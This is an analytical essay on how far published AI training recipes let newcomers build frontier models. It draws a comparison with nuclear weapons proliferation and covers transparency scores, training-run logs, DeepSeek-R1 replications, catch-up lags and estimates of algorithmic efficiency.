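Developers test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and publish more about these tests than about any other part of the recipe. But the scores are hard to check. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies often said little about their methods, and that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

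Teams also use evaluations to make decisions during training. One of the smaller K2-Horizon models dropped about 28 percentage points on a knowledge test partway through mid-training, although its loss looked normal. By the next check it had passed its earlier score. A team that saw only the low score might have abandoned a good run.

### Keeping the chips running

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide the model and the data among many chips that must exchange results constantly. With that many machines, some are always failing. The K2-Horizon team saved a copy of its model, called a checkpoint, about every 250 steps and wrote software to restart a run from the latest good checkpoint. The team has published that software and the layout it used to divide each model among the chips.

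Some published details would be hard to think of without experience. DeepSeek's computers can interrupt a model in the middle of an attempt at a task. *DeepSeek-V4* describes recording every token as the model produces it, so that the attempt can resume where it stopped. It explains that the obvious alternative, restarting the attempt, would gradually teach the model to give shorter answers, because short attempts are more likely to finish before an interruption.

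### Is disclosure increasing?

The transparency index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023, scores companies out of 100. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several old ones stricter, and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which got 14 each. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score halved, and the score of Mistral, a French company that has released many open-weight models, fell by more than two-thirds.

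The index is a poor guide to how much a company has published about training its models, because only 34 of its 100 indicators concern the resources that go into a model. The others cover matters such as safety tests, usage policies and economic effects. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the most influential open-weight developers it scored, averaged 30. The published group averages imply that Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI averaged about 40, although an outsider can learn far more from DeepSeek about how to train a model.

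IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. But IBM's models are not at the frontier, and the five Frontier Model Forum members that the researchers scored all came out in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

### What good reports leave out

Most reports describe the run that worked. Hugging Face complains that these reports make every decision look obvious in hindsight, and admits that it restarted training its own model one trillion tokens into an 11-trillion-token run. Tunstall, a researcher at the company, claims in the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. Neither gives a count, but both have written such papers.

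*Kimi K2* (2025), an earlier Moonshot report, claims that the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with "zero loss spike", meaning no sudden jumps in the loss, which can ruin a run. The claim may well be true, but it covers only the run that produced the model. A newcomer would also want to know how many trial runs came first.

Published costs have the same gap. DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for the base model behind R1, its reasoning model of early 2025, excludes earlier research and ablations (small experiments that change one thing to see whether it helps), according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The figure is roughly what someone who already knew what to do would pay to repeat the final run without mistakes.

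Reports also tend to give a setting without the reason for it. *K2-Horizon* is an exception. The team tested halving the batch size on three small models. Training loss fell by 3 to 5 percent, but on text the models had not seen, two improved by about 1 percent or less and the third did slightly worse. The team still halved the batch size for its largest model. Someone who copied only the final batch size might think the change mattered a great deal.

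Even this release doesn't include all the training data. The pretraining data is available to download, but for the later stages the team provides only the programs that generate the data, and running them again would presumably produce similar but not identical data.

### Two records of difficulty

In 2022 Meta released the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, an imitation of OpenAI's GPT-3, on 992 chips over about two months. Such logbooks are published much less often than good reports. The engineers on duty recorded crashed machines, strange losses and attempted repairs as they happened. The accompanying paper reports at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 machines taken out of service. When the loss diverged, the engineers usually went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They also tried a different method of adjusting the weights, but progress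 stalled and they switched back.

The K2-Horizon logs are a recent counterpart, consisting of numbers instead of diary entries. The team published logs of 58 training runs and counted the loss spikes in them. It counted a spike when the gap between the loss at a step and the median of recent steps was more than five times the usual fluctuation. When the loss went badly wrong, the team restarted the run from an earlier checkpoint, leaving a discarded branch with its own spikes.

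| Model (parameters) | Steps | Spikes in the final history | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 375 billion, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375 billion, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

The models with 3.7 billion and 7 billion parameters had the same data and nearly the same recipe, yet the team rolled one back once and the other 43 times. Evidently, having the recipe is not enough to predict how much trouble a training run will have.

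The worst stretch came late in the first phase of training the largest model. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team's software restarted the run from step 199,500, but the loss spiked again at almost the same place. Ten restarts from there did not fix the problem, but going back to step 196,000 did. New spikes then appeared a few hundred steps later. The software restarted the run from step 200,500 more than forty times, and training got through only after a rollback to step 200,000. The team deliberately set no limit on restarts, treating repeated failure as a signal for an engineer to look at the run and decide how far to go back. Weapons designers described the same kind of judgment to MacKenzie and Spinardi.

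DeepSeek had similar trouble and found that rollbacks alone did not stop the spikes from returning. It traced them to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two remedies, capping those values and having the router use a slightly older copy of the model. The developers say they don't fully understand why these work. Publication has turned a skill that DeepSeek gained by practice into explicit knowledge that anyone can copy, but there is no theory to predict when the remedies will fail.

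### Design and fabrication

Each part of a training recipe involves both knowledge that people can write down, like a weapon design, and work that they have to carry out, like fabrication.

| Part of the recipe | Like a weapon design | Like fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layout, equations and model code | Making the code run efficiently on the chips available |
| Data | Sources, filters and mixture | Collecting, cleaning and generating trillions of tokens |
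| Pretraining | Settings and schedule | The run itself, with its restarts and rollbacks |
| Later stages | Order of the stages and scoring methods | Building environments and generating attempts |
| Evaluation | Choice of tests | Running them and judging odd results |
| Engineering | Software and division of work among chips | Operating the machines and repairing faults |

The chips and the electricity to run them belong in neither column, and correspond more closely to fissile material.

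Open-weight developers have published most of the design knowledge, with the data mixture as the largest gap. They have published less on the fabrication side, but much of what fabrication produces in AI is digital, unlike the output of a bomb factory. A team can put a cleaned dataset, a set of environments or a working program online once and save every later team the labor of making it. Developers can also publish the finished weights, and anyone who downloads them has the product without making it.

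Some items don't fit neatly in either column. The K2-Horizon team published the exact loss values at which its monitoring software restarts a run. These look like part of a design, but they suit the range of losses in that run, so another team would have to watch its own run for a while and set new ones.

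## How far do published recipes take a newcomer in AI?

AI's nearest counterpart to the Nth Country Experiment is probably the rush to reproduce DeepSeek-R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without explaining its training method. DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper on its method in January 2025, and many other groups soon tried to get the same results.

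### Copying DeepSeek-R1

Zhang, Deng and colleagues surveyed these attempts in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (May 2025). DeepSeek had started from V3-Base, a large model it had already pretrained, and used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. The model earned a reward for a correct answer in the right format. DeepSeek published the learning algorithm and the reward rules, but not the training data or the detailed settings of the later stages.

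Many of the groups that tried used distillation, a shortcut DeepSeek had also taken. DeepSeek had R1 write out solutions to hundreds of thousands of problems, then trained smaller models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 family to imitate them. Other groups did the same with their own collections of problems. The table gives percentage scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a 30-question contest for strong high-school students. R1 itself scored 79.8.

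| Project | Worked examples | Score with 32 billion parameters | Score with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own small models | 800,000 | 72.6 | 55.5 |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7 | – |
| Light-R1 | 76,000 | 73.0 | – |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0 | 31.3 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 16,700 | 63.3 | 20.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | – |
| S1k-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | – |
| Open-R1 | 220,000 | – | 36.7 |
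| Synthetic-1 | 894,000 | – | 30.0 |

With 32 billion parameters, AM and Light-R1 matched DeepSeek's small model, and LIMO got most of the way with 817 carefully chosen examples. With 7 billion, no model in the table came close. A shortage of examples can't fully explain the gap, because Synthetic-1 had more than DeepSeek. DeepSeek published neither its examples nor its settings for these small models, so the cause could lie in either.

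Some of the scores may also be too high because the training data may have contained questions from the tests. Only the Light-R1 and LIMO teams reported properly checking for this. The Light-R1 team also found questions from another popular mathematics test in several other projects' data.

All of these projects needed R1's answers as well as DeepSeek's paper. They were like a bomb program that had a working sample bomb, which China never got from Moscow.

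Other groups tried the reinforcement learning itself. According to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used only 8,000 math problems to train a 7-billion-parameter model, and the DeepScaleR project used 40,000 to train one with 1.5 billion. Both reported strong results for models of their size. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project had the most ambitious plan, to reproduce all three stages of DeepSeek's process, but the only Open-R1 model in the survey by Zhang and colleagues comes from the imitation stage.

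None of the reinforcement learning projects in the survey worked at DeepSeek's scale. They all started from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, while V3 has 671 billion. Alibaba had pretrained most of those smaller models, and several projects started from models already trained on R1's answers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that V3 took 3.3 septillion arithmetic operations to train (a septillion is a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and that the May 2025 version of R1 took 4.0 septillion in total. By these estimates, the base model took more than four-fifths of the computation. The groups copying R1 avoided that work by downloading a base model, much as rule 6 spared the Livermore physicists from having to make plutonium.

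The replications therefore show that DeepSeek's method worked for other people on small models. None of them tested whether a newcomer could use the paper to build a model as good as R1.

A case from biology comes closer to Livermore's conditions. In late 2020, Google DeepMind announced the results of AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, though little information about it was public. Like the Livermore physicists, the academics knew it could be done. But they were already specialists in proteins, and AlphaFold 2 took very little computing power by the standards of large language models.

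### Can AI agents reproduce research papers?

A newcomer could also hand the published papers to an AI agent, a model that can write and run programs by itself. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, tested how well agents could reproduce 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. Each agent had to understand a paper's contribution, write the code from scratch and run the experiments. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to divide the work into 8,316 small tasks that could be graded separately, about 416 per paper.

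The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent on average. OpenAI recruited people with doctorates in machine learning to attempt some of the papers, and the agents did not outperform them.

A cheaper version of the test, called Code-Dev, leaves out the experiments. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) explains that the grader judges only whether the code is a correct implementation, without running it or checking the results. Code-Dev therefore tests design alone, while the full version also tests fabrication. The 2025 study used a small set of Code-Dev tasks and stopped its agents after an hour, because the original tests had shown little improvement beyond that point. People usually need far longer than an hour to get a new experiment working, so the agents of early 2025 were probably giving up or repeating themselves when the hardest part of the job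 began.

The 21 percent score is badly out of date. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 126, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the successor to the model in the best agent) scored 142, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 159. Models have therefore improved about as much since PaperBench as they had in the two years before it, and a current agent would almost certainly do much better. But the conference papers in PaperBench describe small experiments, and even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent could keep thousands of chips running through months of crashes and loss spikes.

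### The catch-up lag

The catch-up lag is the time between the first model reaching a capability level and a follower's model matching it. Researchers usually measure it by comparing the best open-weight models with the closed models that companies sell. Epoch AI has measured the lag for general ability and, separately, for hacking skills, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, adds a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), have made their own estimates, AISI's in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The newest figures are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by Raschka, an AI researcher who writes guides to language models.

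| Source | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best from January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | The best from January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Several, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
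| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General | 175 days at release |

Much of the variation comes from the methods. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 153 in November 2025, so by a simple comparison Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the scores are uncertain by several points, and Epoch treats an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag for early 2026 would be six months instead of four.

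The date of measurement also matters, because a model falls further behind every day after its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Raschka measures the lag on the release date, whereas Epoch averages it over every day in its period, so their figures are closer than they look. If a new open-weight leader appeared every four months, each two months behind at release, the lag would rise from two months to six before the next release and average four.

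Epoch AI gives two reasons to think its estimate is too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on the public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best ones.

Estimates disagree on whether the lag is growing. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, report that CAISI found a widening gap between open models and the American frontier. AISI found that the gap was narrowing for hacking, where earlier open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind. Both agencies rated the Chinese model GLM-5.2 highly. CAISI judged it probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, though still well short of the strongest American models.

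A model's lag in months is also a poor measure of its usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, although it was only about four months behind. They think that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that have made Anthropic's models so profitable. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a model four months behind is evidently more useful in 2026 than it was in 2025.

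Fully open models are probably further behind, since the leading open-weight model is rarely fully open. The best evidence for the fully open approach is Ai2's Olmo 3. According to Epoch AI, it outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks and used a sixth as many training tokens, partly by learning from other models' answers. But the largest Olmo 3 has only 32 billion parameters, so its success is weak evidence about the frontier.

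These lags measure how quickly experienced companies follow the leaders, not how far publications alone would take a newcomer. DeepSeek and Moonshot, like OpenAI, have their own staff, data and unpublished experience.

### Matching a secret recipe

OpenAI never published the recipe for GPT-4, so its competitors' progress shows how fast followers can move without one. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On these problems, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus surpassed GPT-4 in March 2024, a year after GPT-4 came out, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 that July.

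Raschka's estimate that Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the frontier seems to contradict this, but it may be too low. Raschka's chart begins in May 2024, and 71 days before the model's release was 13 May, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. If an older model had reached the same score, the chart wouldn't show it.

Reasoning models took less time to reproduce. OpenAI was secretive about o1 too, but DeepSeek released R1 only four months after o1-preview. R1 didn't fully catch up on WeirdML, though. DeepSeek had a big advantage over the companies that had tried to match GPT-4, because it had just finished pretraining V3 and needed only the last and cheapest part of the process.

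Followers can evidently work out a method that its inventors keep secret, if they know that it works and have the resources to try. The effect of publication on their speed is less clear. Epoch AI points out that a company that learned a rival's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. Followers lag by four to six months on average, so better publications could save them little time, unless they would otherwise have to spend much longer experimenting.

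The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. Epoch takes this as a sign that companies still need to test what works even when they copy others' methods.

### Fast and slow followers

Elon Musk's company xAI, which he announced in July 2023, caught up in two years. Its Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index, level with OpenAI's o3 at 147.3. xAI got there largely by using an enormous amount of computing power. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took 500 septillion operations, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, released a month later, but it calls both estimates speculative.

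DeepSeek caught up with far less. Epoch's estimate for R1 is about a tenth of its rough guess for o1. DeepSeek had also developed some of the methods behind its models itself, including the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1.

Meta shows that money, chips and a good recipe aren't always enough. In 2024 it was the leading open-weight developer, and it published a long report on how it had trained Llama 3. Its next model, Llama 4, disappointed many users in April 2025, and the press later reported that Meta had discussed abandoning the largest version in favor of a closed model. DeepSeek's reports on V3 and R1 had come out only a few months before Llama 4, probably too late to change a large training run.

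Outsiders have offered many explanations for Llama 4's problems, but Meta hasn't published a technical account of what went wrong. After Llama 4, Meta spent heavily on hiring researchers from its rivals, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark, a closed model that scored 155.1 on Epoch's index. The best model then available, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7. The recovery fits the idea that Meta had lacked people with the right experience, but a year of further work and new data centers could also explain it.

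Published recipes are only one thing that could have helped the fast followers. Researchers hired from rivals bring unpublished methods with them. Some companies may also train on their rivals' outputs, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing with Claude. Access to chips differs too. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

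Chinese companies may now be finding it harder to obtain chips and model outputs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the US government has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, Anthropic has strengthened its defenses against distillation, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases. The article estimates that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six.

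This is a rough natural experiment, because the published recipes are as available as ever. If the lag grows, chips and outputs must have accounted for some of the earlier progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag in November is only weak evidence against that, since Moonshot may have finished most of its training before the restrictions took effect.

### What a clean test would look like

A clean test would measure what newcomers could do with published recipes alone. The organizers would recruit teams of perhaps five capable machine-learning researchers who had never worked for a leading developer. The teams could read any published work, but they couldn't download an existing model's weights or ask it questions. Like Dobson and Selden, they would keep a log of anything that might have given them a hint.

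The rule against using other models' outputs would be hard to apply, because much of the public training data, including K2-Horizon's, is synthetic. The organizers would have to exclude that data or accept that every team was learning indirectly from older models.

Each team would get the same computing budget to cover experiments, failed runs and the final run. A budget of three times DeepSeek's published cost for the V3 run would be about $17 million per team before salaries. That is little for a government or a large company, but far more than a university department could usually afford.

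The organizers would also have to state the target and the deadline in advance, which Livermore never did. They might ask for a model that matched GPT-4 within 18 months, since V3 scored 133 on Epoch's index and GPT-4 scored 126. They should measure success with private questions so nobody could train for the test.

One team wouldn't be enough, for the same reason as at Livermore. Even if six teams all failed, the result would rule out only success rates above about 39 percent. Some of the teams should have an adviser who had managed large training runs. If those teams finished much sooner than the others, that would be good evidence that newcomers lack something the publications don't convey.

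Nobody appears to have run such a test in public, though a company or government could have run one privately, as Livermore did. The R1 replications had a stated target, but the teams used other people's models and had no common budget. The academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 worked mostly from public information, but they were already experts in the field and set their own limits.

The people with doctorates who attempted part of PaperBench are the closest parallel to the Nth Country Experiment. They were capable researchers working from published papers, and OpenAI had decided in advance how to grade them. But they were reproducing experiments from conference papers, which need only a tiny fraction of the computing power, data and engineering that go into a frontier model.

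## Does the lesson of the bomb carry over to AI?

Since nobody has publicly tested what newcomers can do with published recipes alone, it is tempting to reason from the nuclear record instead:

1. Outsiders could design a bomb.
2. Fissile material was scarce.
3. Few countries therefore built bombs.
4. Training recipes are public, and computing power is scarce.
5. Few developers will therefore build frontier models.

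The claims about bomb design and fissile material mostly hold up. Outsiders at Livermore designed a bomb, though only on paper and with a lot of help, and the early weapons programs mostly had to wait for fissile material.

But scarce material is only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb. Canada, Sweden, West Germany, Italy and Japan could probably have built one and didn't. Iraq had money and equipment but managed its program badly. AI developers have less reason to hold back, because a frontier model can earn its owner a great deal of money and no treaty forbids building one. If restraint kept the number of nuclear states down, there would probably be more AI developers than nuclear states even if the inputs to AI were just as scarce.

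The claim about AI recipes is roughly true of open-weight developers, apart from their data, and mostly false of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Computing power for AI is scarce only at very large scale. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and most of the world's AI computing power probably lies outside the leading laboratories. Many companies own suitable chips and others can rent them, which was never true of plutonium, but few can afford a very large number of chips at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

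The conclusion also depends on what "frontier" means. If it means the best models at any given time, there may well be only a few developers who can build them. If it means models as good as today's best, the number of developers who can build them should grow every year, because training a model of a given quality gets cheaper.

### How a recipe can replace chips

Researchers measure a training recipe by how much computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual definition:

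effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If a new recipe gets the same result with a fifth of the computing power, a developer with 10,000 chips can do what used to take 50,000.

An AI developer with few chips can make up for some of the shortage with a better training recipe, but a better bomb design can do very little to make up for a shortage of fissile material. An implosion bomb needs less highly enriched uranium than a gun-type bomb, so a better design can stretch a limited stock. But a country with no fissile material can't build a bomb however good its design is. Libya had blueprints but no highly enriched uranium, so it couldn't use them to build a bomb.

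How much this helps a follower depends on whether the leader has the better recipe too:

follower's relative position = (follower's chips ÷ leader's chips) × (follower's efficiency ÷ leader's efficiency)

Suppose the leader has ten times as many chips as the follower and a recipe five times as efficient. The follower then has a fiftieth of the leader's effective compute. If the leader publishes its recipe, the follower moves up to a tenth. Later shared improvements leave it at a tenth, so publication can eliminate the leader's advantage in recipes but not its advantage in chips. A follower that only wants to match the leader's current model is better off, because each improvement reduces the number of chips it needs.

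The formula assumes that a recipe multiplies everyone's computing power by the same amount, which is doubtful. In an experiment described by Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older kind of language model, with a training budget of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times that budget. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but that budget is about 100,000 times larger than any in the experiment. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at large scale at only 10 to 50 times, though it also says that some improvements help only with a lot of computing power.

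If that is right, publishing a recipe helps developers with many chips the most and could even widen their lead.

### How fast is efficiency improving?

Better software has made up for weaker hardware before. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a review of fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation, which found that gains from better algorithms were roughly half as large as those from better hardware, or equal to them. Estimates for language models are much higher but very uncertain.

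Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single ability score for each model, *C*. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much a model gains from more computing power, and *b* is the quality of the recipe. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of four models each, all from Meta, because only these had enough data on models of different sizes that shared a recipe. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Each year, a developer could therefore reach the same score with about a sixth of the computing power needed the year before, since e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6.

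The result depends heavily on *k*. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4 a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it, so their full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When they looked at the models with the best recipes, whether or not those models had the highest scores, the central estimate rose to 9.

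The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors international limits on AI development, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in 2025. The paper estimates how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given score falls once someone has reached it, which is closer to what a follower would want to know. For each of a series of scores, the author fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least computing power. The median decline was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to some scores, based on the author's judgment, was almost 60-fold. After allowing for other evidence, the author settled on 20-fold.

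The table applies four estimates to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model from September 2025 that Epoch AI thinks took 3.8 septillion operations to train. The last column shows how long a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips would have to wait to match the leader's current model, if it could use every improvement made in the meantime.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute for the same score a year later (septillion operations) | Wait with a tenth of the chips |
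|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, highest-scoring models | 6× (1× to 50×) | 0.63 (0.08 to 3.8) | 15 months (7 months to forever) |
| Ho and colleagues, best recipes | 9× (3× to 40×) | 0.42 (0.10 to 1.3) | 13 months (7 to 25) |
| Epoch AI newsletter, author's guess | 10× (2× to 50×) | 0.38 (0.08 to 1.9) | 12 months (7 to 40) |
| MIRI | 20× (2× to 200×) | 0.19 (0.02 to 1.9) | 9 months (5 to 40) |

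The central estimates differ by only a few months, which is surprising. The ranges are so wide that someone could use them to defend almost any policy.

MIRI's figure of 0.19 septillion was a forecast for September 2026. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the paper by Ho and colleagues, responded with his own forecast of about 0.3 septillion, which would be a nearly 13-fold fall in a year. That date has passed, but to check the forecasts, someone would have to score new small models on the 2025 version of the index and estimate how much computing power each one took.

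In comments on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Shah first blamed the high figures on two models whose developers had used a great deal of computing power to make up for poor recipes. The author left both out and got 44 and 16 instead of almost 60 and 16, and Shah withdrew the claim. His other points are harder to dismiss. Developers of newer models may have worked harder to score well on these particular tests, and reasoning models use more computing power to answer each question, which the training figures leave out. He therefore thinks even his own forecast overstates real progress.

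It is also unclear how much of this progress comes from recipes in the ordinary sense. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If progress were 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient, but the two designs are not very different. Epoch AI thinks most of the gain may come from better training data, including text written by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early model trained to copy a stronger one, kept 97 percent of that model's ability for about 3 percent of the computing power.

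Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models that had learned from other models, while MIRI included them because real followers do learn this way. MIRI's choice makes more sense for predicting how fast followers catch up. But part of the rate of 20 times a year then comes from access to the leader's model, which the leader can restrict without withholding any papers. Open-weight developers also publish less about their data than about any other part of their method. Both facts suggest that published papers account for less progress than the headline rates imply.

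### What does a published recipe save?

A follower with a good recipe can skip some of the experiments that produced it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses evidence from an earlier estimate for OpenAI and from the documents that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, filed before selling shares in Hong Kong.

| Company | Period | Spending on computing power for research and development | Share on final training runs | Final runs |
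|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

These proportions are almost the reverse of the Manhattan Project's, in which Los Alamos received only 4 percent of the money. In AI, the experiments to find out what works take several times as much computing power as the final training run. A published recipe could therefore save a larger share of a project's total resources than a published bomb design would. AI experiments also occupy the same chips that final runs need, whereas a bomb designer's calculations used no plutonium.

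A follower who could go straight to the final training run would need only a tenth to a quarter of what the company spent. No real follower could save that much, because the rest of the spending also covers synthetic data, unreleased models and research for later models, and a follower would still have to do much of that work.

Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, since followers can learn from the leaders. MiniMax did, but Zhipu's share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share depends on a very uncertain estimate for one video model, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 percent, but that is an underestimate because the total would still include the research for those models. According to Anthropic, MiniMax also collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude, so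 it may have saved on experiments by copying a model rather than by reading papers. Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies are too few to settle the question.

DeepSeek's stated costs cover only the final training run. DeepSeek (2024) reported that V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, nearly 96 percent of them for pretraining, which 2,048 chips finished in under two months. Its $5.576 million cost estimate is the total chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

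The figure for hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's published size and predicted about 2.5 million hours, so DeepSeek had not found a way around the usual relation between computing power and results.

If V3's final run took the same share of the total cost as the final runs in the table, the whole effort cost between $25 million and $58 million. A follower who copied it perfectly would have saved between $19 million and $53 million, which would matter a great deal to a university but hardly at all to Google.

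DeepSeek has struggled since then despite its good recipes. *DeepSeek V4* (2026), from ChinaTalk, a newsletter that translates Chinese reporting, says the company had a serious training failure in mid-2025 while moving from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. It also says the company put off work on generating images and other media, mainly because it was short of computing power and cash, and lost core researchers to rivals. These accounts come mostly from unnamed insiders. If they are accurate, even a company that writes some of the world's best recipes can run short of chips, money and people.

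### Copies, a moving frontier and cheaper chips

The analogy also fails in three ways that have little to do with efficiency.

The first is that a finished AI model, unlike a bomb, can spread without anyone building it again. Anyone can download DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and its license allows almost any use. The number of developers who can train a model is therefore a poor guide to how many people can use one. Users still need chips to run the model, and V4-Pro is far too big for an ordinary computer, so most will pay someone else to run it. When V4-Pro came out in April 2026, The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* listed DeepSeek's price as $3.48 for a million tokens of output, against $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

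For someone who only wants to use a capable model, releasing the weights therefore matters far more than releasing the training recipe. The recipe matters to someone who wants to build the next model or can't get the weights.

Another difference is that a bomb stays useful after better ones are built. A copy of the 1945 plutonium bomb would still destroy a city, and a country with a few of them could deter an invasion even if its neighbor's bombs were far better. Today, an AI company that only matched the best model of 2023 would find few paying customers. Building the best model also keeps getting more expensive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, discusses a projection that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's, which would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The moving frontier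 therefore supports the conclusion that few developers will compete to build the best models.

The lesson of the bomb is much less reassuring about the misuse of AI. Someone who wants a model's help to break into a hospital's computers doesn't need the best model, only one that is good enough, although they will need a better one as hospitals use better models for defense.

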